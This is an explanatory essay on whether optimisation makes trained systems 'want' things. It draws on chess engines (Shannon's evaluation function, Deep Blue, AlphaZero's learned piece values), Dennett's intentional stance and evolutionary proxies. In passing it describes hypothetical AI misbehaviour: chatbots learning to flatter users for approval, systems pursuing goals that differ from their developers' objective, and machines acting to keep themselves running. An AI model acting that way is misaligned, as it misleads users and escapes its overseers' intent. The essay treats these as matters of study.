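# Does optimisation make trained systems want things? The chess engine's queen and the peacock's train as analogies

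## What does it mean to say that a trained system wants something?

People who work on artificial intelligence often say that a program "wants" to win, "tries" to avoid a loss or "prefers" one outcome to another. This is usually harmless shorthand, but it matters more when people use it to predict what capable machines will do, as several prominent writers on AI risk do. They argue that a system trained hard enough against a score will pursue outcomes, possibly different ones from those its developers intended.

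A system can behave as if it wants something without feeling anything. If an opponent threatens a strong chess engine's queen, the engine will usually move the queen to safety, shield it, or answer with a bigger threat elsewhere. If the opponent attacks in a cleverer way, the engine finds another reply. An opponent who assumes that the engine wants to keep its queen will predict its moves rather well, although nobody thinks the engine has feelings about the piece.

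The peacock's long, bright train of feathers makes him easier for predators to see and slows his escape. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it as an example in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Soares is its president. MIRI expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that someone who knew only the rules of natural selection could hardly have foreseen such an ornament. The usual explanation of the train is that peahens choose showy males. If that is right, selection for offspring has left peahens with a taste that nobody would have guessed from those rules.

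### How training and selection work

An *objective* is the score that training or selection pushes up or down. It might be the number of games won for a chess program, the error in its guesses about the next word for a language model, and reproductive success for an animal. *Optimisation* is any process that repeatedly changes or chooses something so that it scores better on an objective.

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The biggest networks have many billions of them, and they start out random. *Gradient descent* is the method that improves them. The training program gives the network an input, measures the error in its output, and works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. Then it nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers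 it. For one parameter *w* and an error *L*, the rule is

new *w* = old *w* − η × (d*L*/d*w*)

where d*L*/d*w* is the slope of the error with respect to that parameter and η is a small step size. If the slope is positive, a larger *w* would make the error worse, so the rule makes *w* smaller. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times, and at no point does an engineer decide what job a given parameter will do.

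*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for each move. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions followed by higher reward more likely. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, the host Spencer Greenberg describes how language models are usually trained. They first learn to predict the next word of a huge body of text, then learn from sample answers that people have written and from people's ratings of the model's own answers. Soares adds a newer stage, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning about a problem such as a maths puzzle, and training reinforces the chains that end in the correct solution.

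In natural selection, individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and traits that go along with more surviving offspring become more common. This happens without a training program or any calculation of slopes. Soares still counts it as a hill-climbing process, while granting that it differs from gradient descent.

These processes keep whatever internal machinery happens to produce good results, rather than installing a desire directly. Soares gives the example of chatbots that learn from users' approval. A model that has learned to help people and one that has learned to flatter them may get about as many thumbs-up during training, so the data don't determine which will emerge. With human taste, we already know the outcome. For our ancestors, enjoying sugar went along with finding energy-rich food, and so with surviving, but people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet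 and has no nutritional value. Sweetness is a *proxy*, something that went along with the objective during training or selection but can stop doing so later.

### Three senses of "want"

A system has a *behavioural want* if it tends to steer towards an outcome despite varied obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can look for one by blocking the system's usual route to that outcome and seeing whether it finds another.

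A *represented goal* is something inside a system that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to choose what to do. Behaviour in familiar situations is poor evidence for one. *The Road to Wanting*, a page on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. Nobody could tell them apart on the usual route, but only the driver who knows the map could plot a path to a new address.

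A *felt desire* is an experience, such as a hungry person's desire for food. Yudkowsky and Soares write in "Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism" (*If Anyone Builds It*) that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no such experience. They are unusually confident about this because Deep Blue was an older kind of program whose makers understood its code in detail. They add that a rising human player who suddenly lost all enjoyment and ambition would be severely impaired, whereas Deep Blue could play well without these motives because it had never relied on them.

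Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, thinks a system cares about things only if it has to keep itself in existence, a condition more basic than experience, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). A living cell must let nutrients in through its membrane and still hold together, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad. What a chatbot writes neither maintains nor endangers it. The essay concludes that self-preservation could never be a mere subgoal of a machine with some other task, but this confuses caring about survival with acting to survive. Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but a machine could still keep itself running because its task required it, whether or not anything mattered to it.

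Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the behavioural sense. In *Learning to Want*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that such an AI "will behave as though it wants things", meaning that it will reliably steer towards certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles and adapt as circumstances change. It may or may not also have human-style feelings. *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?*, from Cold Takes, uses "aim" in much the same way. An AI "aims" for some state of the world as a chess program aims for checkmate, through choices, calculations and plans.

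### From the rock to the beaver

Anticipating and adapting come in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares rank some examples. The lowest is a rock rolling down a hill. It will get stuck in any ravine on the way, though a physicist might joke that it wants to be nearer the centre of the Earth. If an object kept changing course to get around the ravines and reached the bottom, Yudkowsky and Soares would start to say that it behaved as if it wanted to be lower.

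A thermostat comes a little closer to wanting something. It keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F (about 21°C to 23°C) across a fair range of conditions. The simplest kind uses two strips of different metals, welded together, which bend as they warm and trip a switch when they bend far enough. It doesn't record the temperature as a number, make predictions, weigh alternatives or learn. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the thermostat will run the heater indefinitely. The engineer who built it foresaw what switching on the heat would do, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn against crediting the device with its maker's foresight or aims. For example, Deep Blue's engineers hoped for scientific fame and promotion inside IBM, but the machine itself steered the positions on a chessboard.

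The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described how the digger wasp *Sphex* drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was below, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported getting the same result forty times. Writers have long used the story to show an animal running through a script. But when Fabre tried the trick on another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A version that circulated among early computer scientists came from a retelling that left out the second colony.

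The omission matters because the two colonies suggest opposite conclusions about what is presumably much the same brain. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this. The adaptable wasps may have learned from failure, or they may have followed a slightly higher-level rule about skipping steps when a routine stalls. The stubborn wasps may be flexible animals with a glitch in one odd situation. Testing an animal with a single obstacle, however many times, gives little evidence about how well it can steer.

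A beaver, they suggest, comes closer to wanting something. Their layman's guess is that it can treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work, so that if the twigs it fetches are rotten and snap, it looks for another sort. They argue more broadly that each increment of prediction and planning brings benefits that outweigh its energy use, long before anything like human thought appears. Otherwise, they argue, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy. This is suggestive at best, since a larger brain may be useful in other ways, but it explains why they expect wanting to arrive gradually, with no sharp line between machines that have it and machines that don't.

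### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) worked out what we commit ourselves to when we say that a system wants something. He used the example of a chess-playing computer, and asked how an opponent might predict its next move.

From the *physical stance*, a chess computer's opponent predicts its behaviour by applying the laws of nature to its physical state. This is possible in principle but far too laborious for predicting moves, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, the opponent uses knowledge of the program and assumes that every part works as designed, much as a typist expects the bell when the carriage nears the margin. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent ignores the inner workings and credits the machine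 with goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and information about the board. The opponent then works out the most rational move given both and assumes that the machine will choose it.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so only the intentional stance worked in play. He regarded the question of whether the computer really has beliefs and desires as misplaced. His definition requires only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict behaviour, and the predictions are the same if one speaks of "belief-analogues" instead. The choice of stance is practical. Anyone may decline to treat the computer as rational "and accept its checkmates", and the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing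 it, without contradiction.

Kasparov did more or less what Dennett recommended. After beating an early version of Deep Blue in 1996, he wrote that he had tried to deny the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards, because without one it drifted. He thought that perhaps his biggest advantage was that he could "figure out its priorities and adjust" his play. He lost to Deep Blue a year later. Dennett had called predicting a machine's moves this way precarious, partly because the person making the predictions may be worse than the machine at finding the best move.

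Dennett then extended the method to living things. He imagined travellers reaching a distant planet and finding objects that move about, multiply and decay. If natural selection has shaped them, he argued, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. An observer can therefore estimate what they need, attribute to them desires that would serve those needs, and begin predicting their behaviour. He granted that this is anthropomorphism, but called it "conceptually innocent" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to the creatures, not human tastes.

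Dennett infers desires from needs, on the assumption that selection has produced something close to an optimal design. The peacock is a difficult case for this method. An observer who applied it to peahens would list food, safety and healthy chicks, but would probably not think of mates with enormous tails. Although Dennett allows such ascriptions to be revised as evidence comes in, knowing what selection rewarded gives an observer only a first guess at what the animal pursues. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that engineers who know what they trained a network to do will likewise have only a first guess at what it pursues.

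### The argument in four claims

The case for expecting wants in trained systems, and unexpected ones, comes down to four claims:

1. Optimisation yields competence.
2. Competence at hard tasks requires steering, that is, reaching outcomes in spite of obstacles.
3. Steering of that kind amounts to wanting.
4. What the system wants need not match the objective that shaped it.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, makes nearly the same argument. The least controversial part is that optimisation produces competence. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and no human games to learn from, and within three days played better than any human.

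MIRI's researchers link competence to steering by arguing that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. They reason that events keep disrupting plans, so only a system that re-plans and persists will finish. Their example is Stockfish, the top chess engine, which changes its tactics at once when an opponent interferes and never stops playing to win. Stockfish can show that skill and steering go together in chess, but not that they must go together in other work. For superintelligence, MIRI writes that goal-orientation "seems very close to necessary". If the claim is right, systems should look more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, which observers can check.

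*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the blog Computational Complexity, bluntly objects to equating steering with wanting. The reviewer argues that computers follow instructions, that our inability to understand a complicated program is no evidence that it has desires, and that any goal-oriented behaviour is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". This may be correct as a denial that computers feel desire, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that they do. The objection does little against their behavioural claim, since they predict that training will produce goal-oriented behaviour. One reader replied that following instructions at a low level might just be agency when described at a higher level.

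The reviewer's better complaint is that the book begins by reasoning about AI *as though* it had wants and then, in later chapters, goes "all in". Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly warns that the intentional stance helps people predict a chess program, but that they should not take it too literally. The remedy is to check that each prediction follows from the steering alone. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this check when they reject the idea that overworked AIs would turn vengeful, because wanting in the behavioural sense does not imply a capacity for resentment.

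The other three claims do not imply that a system's wants will differ from its developers' objective. A system could steer skilfully towards exactly what its developers scored, as Stockfish seems to do. MIRI's evidence for expecting a mismatch comes mainly from human evolution, such as the sweet tooth that now draws people to junk food. The *Human Progress* essay resists one use of that evidence, doubting that machines will share evolved goals such as self-preservation unless people breed them under blind selection. That is a reason to doubt that an AI's wants would resemble an animal's, but it leaves open whether they would match the developers' objective.

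Good performance during training cannot show what a system wants. Soares compares the theory that early humans cared about reproduction itself with the theory that they cared about other things that happened to lead to it. Both predict that cleverer humans will leave more descendants in the ancestral environment, so an observer could not tell which is true by watching them thrive there. But the first predicts that humans with new technology will compete for places in sperm and egg banks as hard as they compete for higher education, while the second predicts that they will invent birth control.

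## Why does a chess engine protect its queen?

When a hand-coded chess engine saves a threatened queen, anyone can trace the move to a number in the code. Later engines learned to play from the results of games, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much a queen counts in their play.

### Counting pieces and looking ahead

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), set out a plan that chess programmers built on for decades. The program must first list its legal moves, which it does with a separate routine for each kind of piece. The bishop's routine, for example, steps outward along each diagonal and lists the squares the bishop can reach until a piece or the edge of the board blocks the way. The program then discards any move that would leave its own king under attack. A program that does only this can play legal chess by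 choosing moves at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and usually won in four or five moves.

To choose well, a program has to compare where its moves lead. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each of the opponent's replies leads to another, so the possibilities branch into a *search tree*. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand ways to play one move and one reply. For a game of 40 moves a side, there are about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. A machine that checked a million of these lines every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

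A machine that could search every possible line of play to the end of the game would not need piece values. It could calculate whether each position was won, drawn or lost, and losing a queen would matter only if it changed the result. Shannon imagined two players with this ability looking over the board, then either agreeing to a draw or one of them resigning before the first move.

Real programs stop after a few moves and need some way to judge positions in which nobody has won yet. The *evaluation function* does this by giving a position a number without looking further ahead. Shannon's illustrative version, in a more compact notation, was:

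*f* = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for pawns with various structural weaknesses, and M stands for the legal moves available. A high score is good for White. The king gets 200 points, more than all the other pieces together, so no other gain can make up for checkmate.

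The queen's value of nine points came from human players. Shannon described such principles as generalisations from many games, with only "a kind of statistical validity", and warned that the piece values hold only when other things are equal. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Point Value* also calls them a rule of thumb from human experience. It adds that material, the total value of each side's pieces, is usually the most influential term in a program's evaluation.

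The program applies these numbers to the search tree using a rule called *minimax*. Each of the program's moves gets the score that would follow from the opponent's best reply, and the program plays the move with the highest score. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies bring the scores to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. A deeper search applies the same rule backwards from the end of the tree, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

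A program will protect its queen if it counts material and assumes that its opponent will make the best reply. Suppose material is level, the program is playing White, and a Black bishop attacks White's queen. If White ignores the threat, Black's best reply is to take the queen, and the score falls to −9, or to −6 if White can recapture the bishop. If White moves the queen to a safe square, the score stays near zero. The program therefore moves the queen, shields it, or makes some other move that limits the worst-case loss, even though its code contains no instruction to defend queens.

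Programmers later found that they could skip much of the tree with a shortcut called *alpha-beta pruning*. In Shannon's example, the program might first calculate that White's first move guarantees +1, then find a reply to the second move that scores −7. Black can hold White to −7 or less after the second move, so it can't beat the first, and the program need not examine Black's other replies. Alpha-beta pruning never changes the score that minimax would give the best move. It saves far more work if the program examines good moves first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the many tricks that hand-built engines use to sort their moves for this reason.

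An engine that stops searching at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to retake, counting the pieces puts White nine points ahead, but Black's next move erases that lead. Shannon therefore proposed following forcing moves until the position settles, and only then counting the pieces. Later engines do much the same.

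### A queen worth giving up

A program that values its queen at nine points can still sacrifice it, as in an old trick called the *smothered mate*. Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. Black's king is in the corner on h8, with Black pawns on g7 and h7 and a Black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4, with a clear diagonal to g8. No other Black piece guards f7 or g8.

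White plays the queen to g8, giving check. The king can't capture it because the knight guards that square, so the rook has to. The knight then moves to f7, giving check again. This is checkmate, because the king's own rook and pawns fill every square around it and nothing can take the knight.

A search that stops after Black's reply ends with the rook taking the queen. It scores the line at −9, so minimax ranks almost every other line higher and the program keeps its queen. If the search goes one half-move (one side's turn) deeper, it reaches the mate. If the program counts checkmate as the loss of the king, worth 200, the line scores 200 − 9 = +191, and the program gives up the queen.

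The programmer gave the queen the same value in both searches. Someone who watched only the shallow search might well conclude that the program would never give up its queen, and would then lose to the deeper one. Shannon wrote that such a machine would "readily sacrifice a queen" for mate or for more material later, provided that the whole sequence fitted within its computing limits. He also listed this mate, under the name "Philidor Legacy", among the patterns that a master knows by heart. A program that searches far enough can play it without having the pattern in memory.

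Hand-built engines rarely miss anything that short, because their programmers make them search further after a check. But any engine that stops searching before the end of the game must rely on its evaluation function beyond some depth. It will score a sacrifice that pays off only beyond that depth as a loss of material, unless another term in the evaluation makes up the difference.

### Deep Blue

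IBM built Deep Blue on the same plan. In *Deep Blue* (2001), the machine's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, attribute its 1997 victory over Kasparov to several factors, including a single-chip search engine, many such chips running in parallel, a strong emphasis on extending the search along selected lines, and a complex evaluation function. The machine had 480 of these chips, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999).

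Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, say Deep Blue examined two billion positions a second and had a fairly simple, "dumb" evaluator. Both descriptions look wrong. Lecture slides on the designers' paper, *Deep Blue*, give each chip's speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which makes at most 1.2 billion for the whole machine. The designers also listed the complexity of the evaluation function among the reasons for their success.

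Their main point still holds after the corrections. Kasparov told an interviewer in 1989, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!", and he apparently thought that strong play needed an intuition that no program could have. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", partly because he could find no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back. He had believed that a computer couldn't judge the long-term effects of a change in the pawn structure. Deep Blue didn't need anything like his intuition to make the move. Some mixture of later gains found by its search and positional terms in its evaluation outweighed the value of a pawn, just as mate outweighs that of a queen.

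Even in this tradition, some of the numbers were tuned automatically. Shannon suggested that a second program might vary the coefficients and keep the ones that won the most games, though he doubted that the methods known in 1950 were practical. Silver and colleagues report that the makers of Stockfish set its weights in 2016 by a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. They also describe an earlier program by Donald Beal and Martin Smith that started with random piece values and improved them by playing against itself. People had still decided that a position's score should depend on piece values before the program worked out what those values were.

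### An engine that learned from results

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, removed that decision too. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a *policy*, which is a probability for each possible move, and a *value*, which is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts how the game will end.

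AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules, an input format that matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (for setting the amount of random variation in training) and a maximum game length. They gave it no piece values, and the input marks the squares that hold queens in the same way as those that hold pawns. Every training game was scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, whatever pieces were left.

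The network's parameters started out random, and AlphaZero played against itself. Before each move it ran 800 simulated continuations. The search favoured moves that the network rated as likely, moves that led to positions with high predicted values, and moves that it had not yet tried much. It then chose among the moves according to how often it had visited them. After the games, gradient descent adjusted the parameters to reduce this error:

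*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

In the first term, *z* is the actual result and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so training makes the predictions more accurate. The second term is smallest when the policy **p** matches **π**, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The last term discourages very large parameters, and none of the terms refers to material.

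AlphaZero's training took about nine hours and, according to Silver and colleagues, 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. In several games it sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage, which Silver and colleagues took as a sign that its evaluation depends more on context than rule-based evaluation does. DeepMind also trained separate networks with the same design for Go and for shogi (Japanese chess). As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for one of these games cannot play another well, so anything AlphaZero learns about queens comes from chess.

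Stockfish has since moved in the same direction. Version 12 added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and kept the alpha-beta search that uses those evaluations to pick a move. Version 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. The Stockfish team says Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, is stronger still. Today's leading engine thus combines a learned evaluation with a search procedure that people wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares note on If Anyone Builds It that such an engine gets worse without its network, and much weaker if it can look only one move ahead.

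In Stockfish, a score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. Since version 15.1, the developers have tied it to the likelihood of winning.

### How a reward for winning strengthens queen-saving

A small example with invented numbers shows how a learner can pick up the habit of saving its queen when its reward depends only on winning. Suppose that its queen is under attack. It saves the queen with probability *p* and otherwise loses it, and at first *p* is 0.5. The learner goes on to win 60% of the games in which it saves the queen and 10% of those in which it doesn't. A win earns 1 and any other result earns 0. The expected reward is then

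*J* = 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

which comes to 0.35 at the start.

Because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, training usually adjusts its *log-odds* instead, θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value. At *p* = 0.5 the log-odds are zero. The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is

d*J*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Training here follows the gradient uphill to increase a reward, rather than downhill to reduce an error, so a step of size 1 adds 0.125 to θ. The probability of saving the queen becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.125)), or about 53%.

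Counting games gives the same figure. In 100 games, the learner saves its queen in 50 and wins 30 of those. It loses the queen in the other 50 and wins 5. The simplest policy-gradient method makes whatever the learner did in a won game more likely and changes nothing after other games. At *p* = 0.5, each win with the queen raises θ by 0.5, which makes saving the queen more likely, and each win without it lowers θ by 0.5, which makes losing it more likely. The total change is (30 − 5) × 0.5 = 12.5, or 0.125 per game.

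If the winning percentages stay the same, about 26 such steps bring the probability to 90%. Progress then slows, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* approaches 1.

The slope has the opposite sign in the smothered mate position. Suppose the learner always wins there if it gives up the queen, and wins 60% of the time if it keeps it. The slope is 0.25 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.1, and one step lowers the probability of keeping the queen to about 47.5%. A network that can tell the two kinds of position apart can learn from the same reward to save its queen in one and sacrifice it in the other.

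AlphaZero's policy learns less directly, by copying the search instead of following the reward. With a win worth +1, a loss worth −1 and no draws, the average result in the first example is +0.2 after saving the queen and −0.8 after losing it. Predicting those averages minimises the squared error, so training pushes the value output towards them. The search then simulates moves that save the queen more often, and training pulls the policy towards the moves that the search simulated most.

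### When the queen's worth appears, and when it changes

The example shows that queen-saving could arise this way. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a real network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved a copy of the network every thousand. Using 100,000 positions from human games, they found the piece values that best predicted the network's value output from the difference in piece counts alone, for each copy they examined. After 128,000 steps, the fitted values were close to those in chess books.

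McGrath and colleagues also compared material with five other concepts from Stockfish's old evaluation function. Material was the first to help predict AlphaZero's output, at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps or later. Human beginners also start with piece values. The researchers concluded that the network learned most of what it knew about material between steps 10,000 and 30,000, within the first 3% of training, and refined it afterwards.

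A fitted weight shows only a correlation, so the network might rely on something that usually accompanies an extra queen. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, but they also had evidence from play. They gave Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, 100 random games between the 16,000-step and 32,000-step versions before he had seen any of their other results. He judged that the earlier version understood material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, whereas the later one valued material soundly. In further games, he thought the 32,000-step version underestimated the 64,000-step version's long-term sacrifices. The network therefore learned to hold on to its pieces before it learned more about when to give them up.

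If the queen's worth comes from its usefulness for winning, it should change when the rules do. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, tested nine altered versions of chess, though their purpose was to find appealing new games. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version and on ordinary chess, with the same settings, and had it play 10,000 fast games against itself under each set of rules. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts the result *z* from the differences in piece counts *d*:

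*g* = tanh(*w* · *d*)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The fitting procedure chose the weights *w* that made (*z* − *g*)² smallest on average, and the researchers divided every weight by the pawn's, so that a pawn is always worth 1. These are some of their results:

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
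| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may always move one or two squares ("Torpedo") | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The figures for ordinary chess are close to Shannon's, and the queen's 9.5 is within the range of 8.5 to 10 found in human systems. In the last two rows, the queen moves as before, but its value falls because pawns, the unit of value, have become more useful. In Torpedo chess, for instance, they can reach the far side of the board faster and become queens.

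Tomašev and colleagues fitted these values to the results of AlphaZero's games, so the values describe those games rather than the inside of the network. McGrath and colleagues fitted theirs to the network's own predictions, but only for ordinary chess. The two sets of values agree for ordinary chess, so it is reasonable to read the other rows as a rough guide to what the retrained networks had learned.

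In another version of chess, players may capture their own pieces. The fitted value of the queen there is 9.42, almost the same as in ordinary chess, yet AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen. These moves made up about 1% of all self-captures, and most were unnecessary captures in positions that it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues point out that training gave AlphaZero no incentive to win quickly. Training also gave it no reason to keep its queen once the queen made no difference to the result, which bears on whether such an engine wants its queen.

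Shannon's formula values a queen at nine pawns. A programmer who used it for the version of chess in which pawns can move sideways would have to find out that nine was too high and change the number by hand. DeepMind's researchers ran AlphaZero's training again under the new rules, and in the games that followed a queen was worth about six pawns. The queen's value in AlphaZero therefore came from optimisation for winning rather than from a number that a programmer had entered.

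## Does the engine want its queen, want to win, or want nothing?

Someone who watches a chess engine save its queen in game after game could explain the habit in three ways. The engine might want its queen. It might want to win, and save the queen because having one helps. Or it might want nothing, in which case the purpose exists only in the observer's description. All three explanations usually fit the engine's moves, so the observer has to look for situations in which they don't all fit.

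### The queen as a means to winning

A *final want* is a behavioural want whose object the system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental want* lasts only while its object helps the system reach something else. If the engine wants its queen at all, the want is instrumental, because the engine gives up its queen in situations where a player who wanted queens for their own sake would not. It gives the queen away in the smothered mate if it searches deep enough to find the checkmate. Under the rules that let players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen in games that it was already winning.

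A hand-built engine that stops searching before a winning sacrifice pays off will usually keep its queen, as if it wanted the queen for its own sake. So the same program can treat the queen as a means over short stretches of play and as something close to an end over longer ones.

The single assumption that the engine wants to win accounts for both the queens it saves and the queens it sacrifices. It also lets people who play much worse than the engine be fairly sure who will win, even though they can't work out its next move.

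The description is slightly too generous, even within chess. A person who badly wanted to beat a weak opponent might set a trap that a master would avoid. An ordinary engine uses minimax, which scores each move against the opponent's best reply, so the opponent's weakness doesn't raise the trap's score. More exactly, these engines steer towards the best result they can get against strong play.

The description "wants to win" predicts almost nothing about what the engine does outside the game. If the opponent overturns the board, walks off or reaches for the plug, the engine does nothing about it.

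### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett once heard a chess programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to the statement "I should get my queen out early". He told the story in "A Cure for the Common Code", a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* later reprinted in Dennett's *Brainstorms*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the story as a widely cited objection to Fodor.

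Fodor, a philosopher of mind, held that having a belief or desire involves an inner symbol for what is believed or desired. If Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice, something in her head stands for drinking orange juice, and that symbol helps move her legs. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program seems to be a counterexample, since it acts on a belief it does not explicitly represent.

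Fodor replied by separating representations from the rules for handling them. The program represents the position of the pieces, but it never looks up a rule about bringing out the queen, so his theory doesn't require the program to contain one. People likewise follow rules of logic without reciting them.

In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett said he had praised the usefulness of belief-and-desire talk as warmly as anyone, but had not seen an argument that its usefulness shows there are real inner beliefs and desires of Fodor's kind. He allowed that inner items might carry meaning and cause behaviour, yet be too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate the everyday notions. He still thought Fodor's assumption was worth trying out. He compared it to treating genes as simple units written in DNA, which had taught biologists a great deal even if the details later turned out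 to be messier.

For Dennett, two systems can want the same things even if they work differently inside. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) retells Dennett's example of two robots that both behave like a woman called Mary. One closely copies her mental processes, while the other reaches the same outputs by a different computation. Dennett would ascribe the same beliefs and desires to both. By that standard, Stockfish and AlphaZero can both want to win, although they search in different ways.

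This is fine for predicting moves in familiar conditions, but the inner workings matter when conditions change. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagined several programs that all bring the queen out early:

- One has a rule that sets the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Early in the game this is usually the queen, so the program does construct the goal that Dennett could not find.
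- Another considers its weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only if their moves score too low. Its scoring suits the middle of the game, when aggressive moves are easier to find, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- A third uses poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarked that early deployment is then really the opponent's goal.
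- A fourth contains a direct instruction to deploy the queen early and simply executes it. The programmer believed in the rule, but Cummins denied that the program does, any more than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when someone pulls it.

Against strong opponents, a spectator might never tell these programs apart. Against beginners, the third would probably keep its queen back, because nobody would force it out, while the fourth would still bring its queen out early. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" would then be true only of the fourth.

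Winning comes closer to meeting Fodor's demand than early queen moves do. AlphaZero's value output represents the expected result, and its search uses that output to choose moves, so winning is a represented goal in a modest sense. But the preference for high values over low ones is part of the search procedure, which AlphaZero executes without representing it. By Cummins's distinction, the apparent want consists of a represented forecast and an executed rule.

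### When talk of wanting is justified

Critics often complain that Dennett's approach is too permissive because he applied it even to thermostats. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test that he called the *unity condition*. Under this test, people may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

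Bennett imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The creature gets food this way, but one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that it wants food adds nothing to the explanation. Now suppose that an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and gives chase in a third. The stimuli and the movements differ each time, and the episodes are alike only in that the animal can do something to get food and does it. Bennett thought that this justifies saying the animal wants food, even though each episode also has a deeper and more precise chemical explanation.

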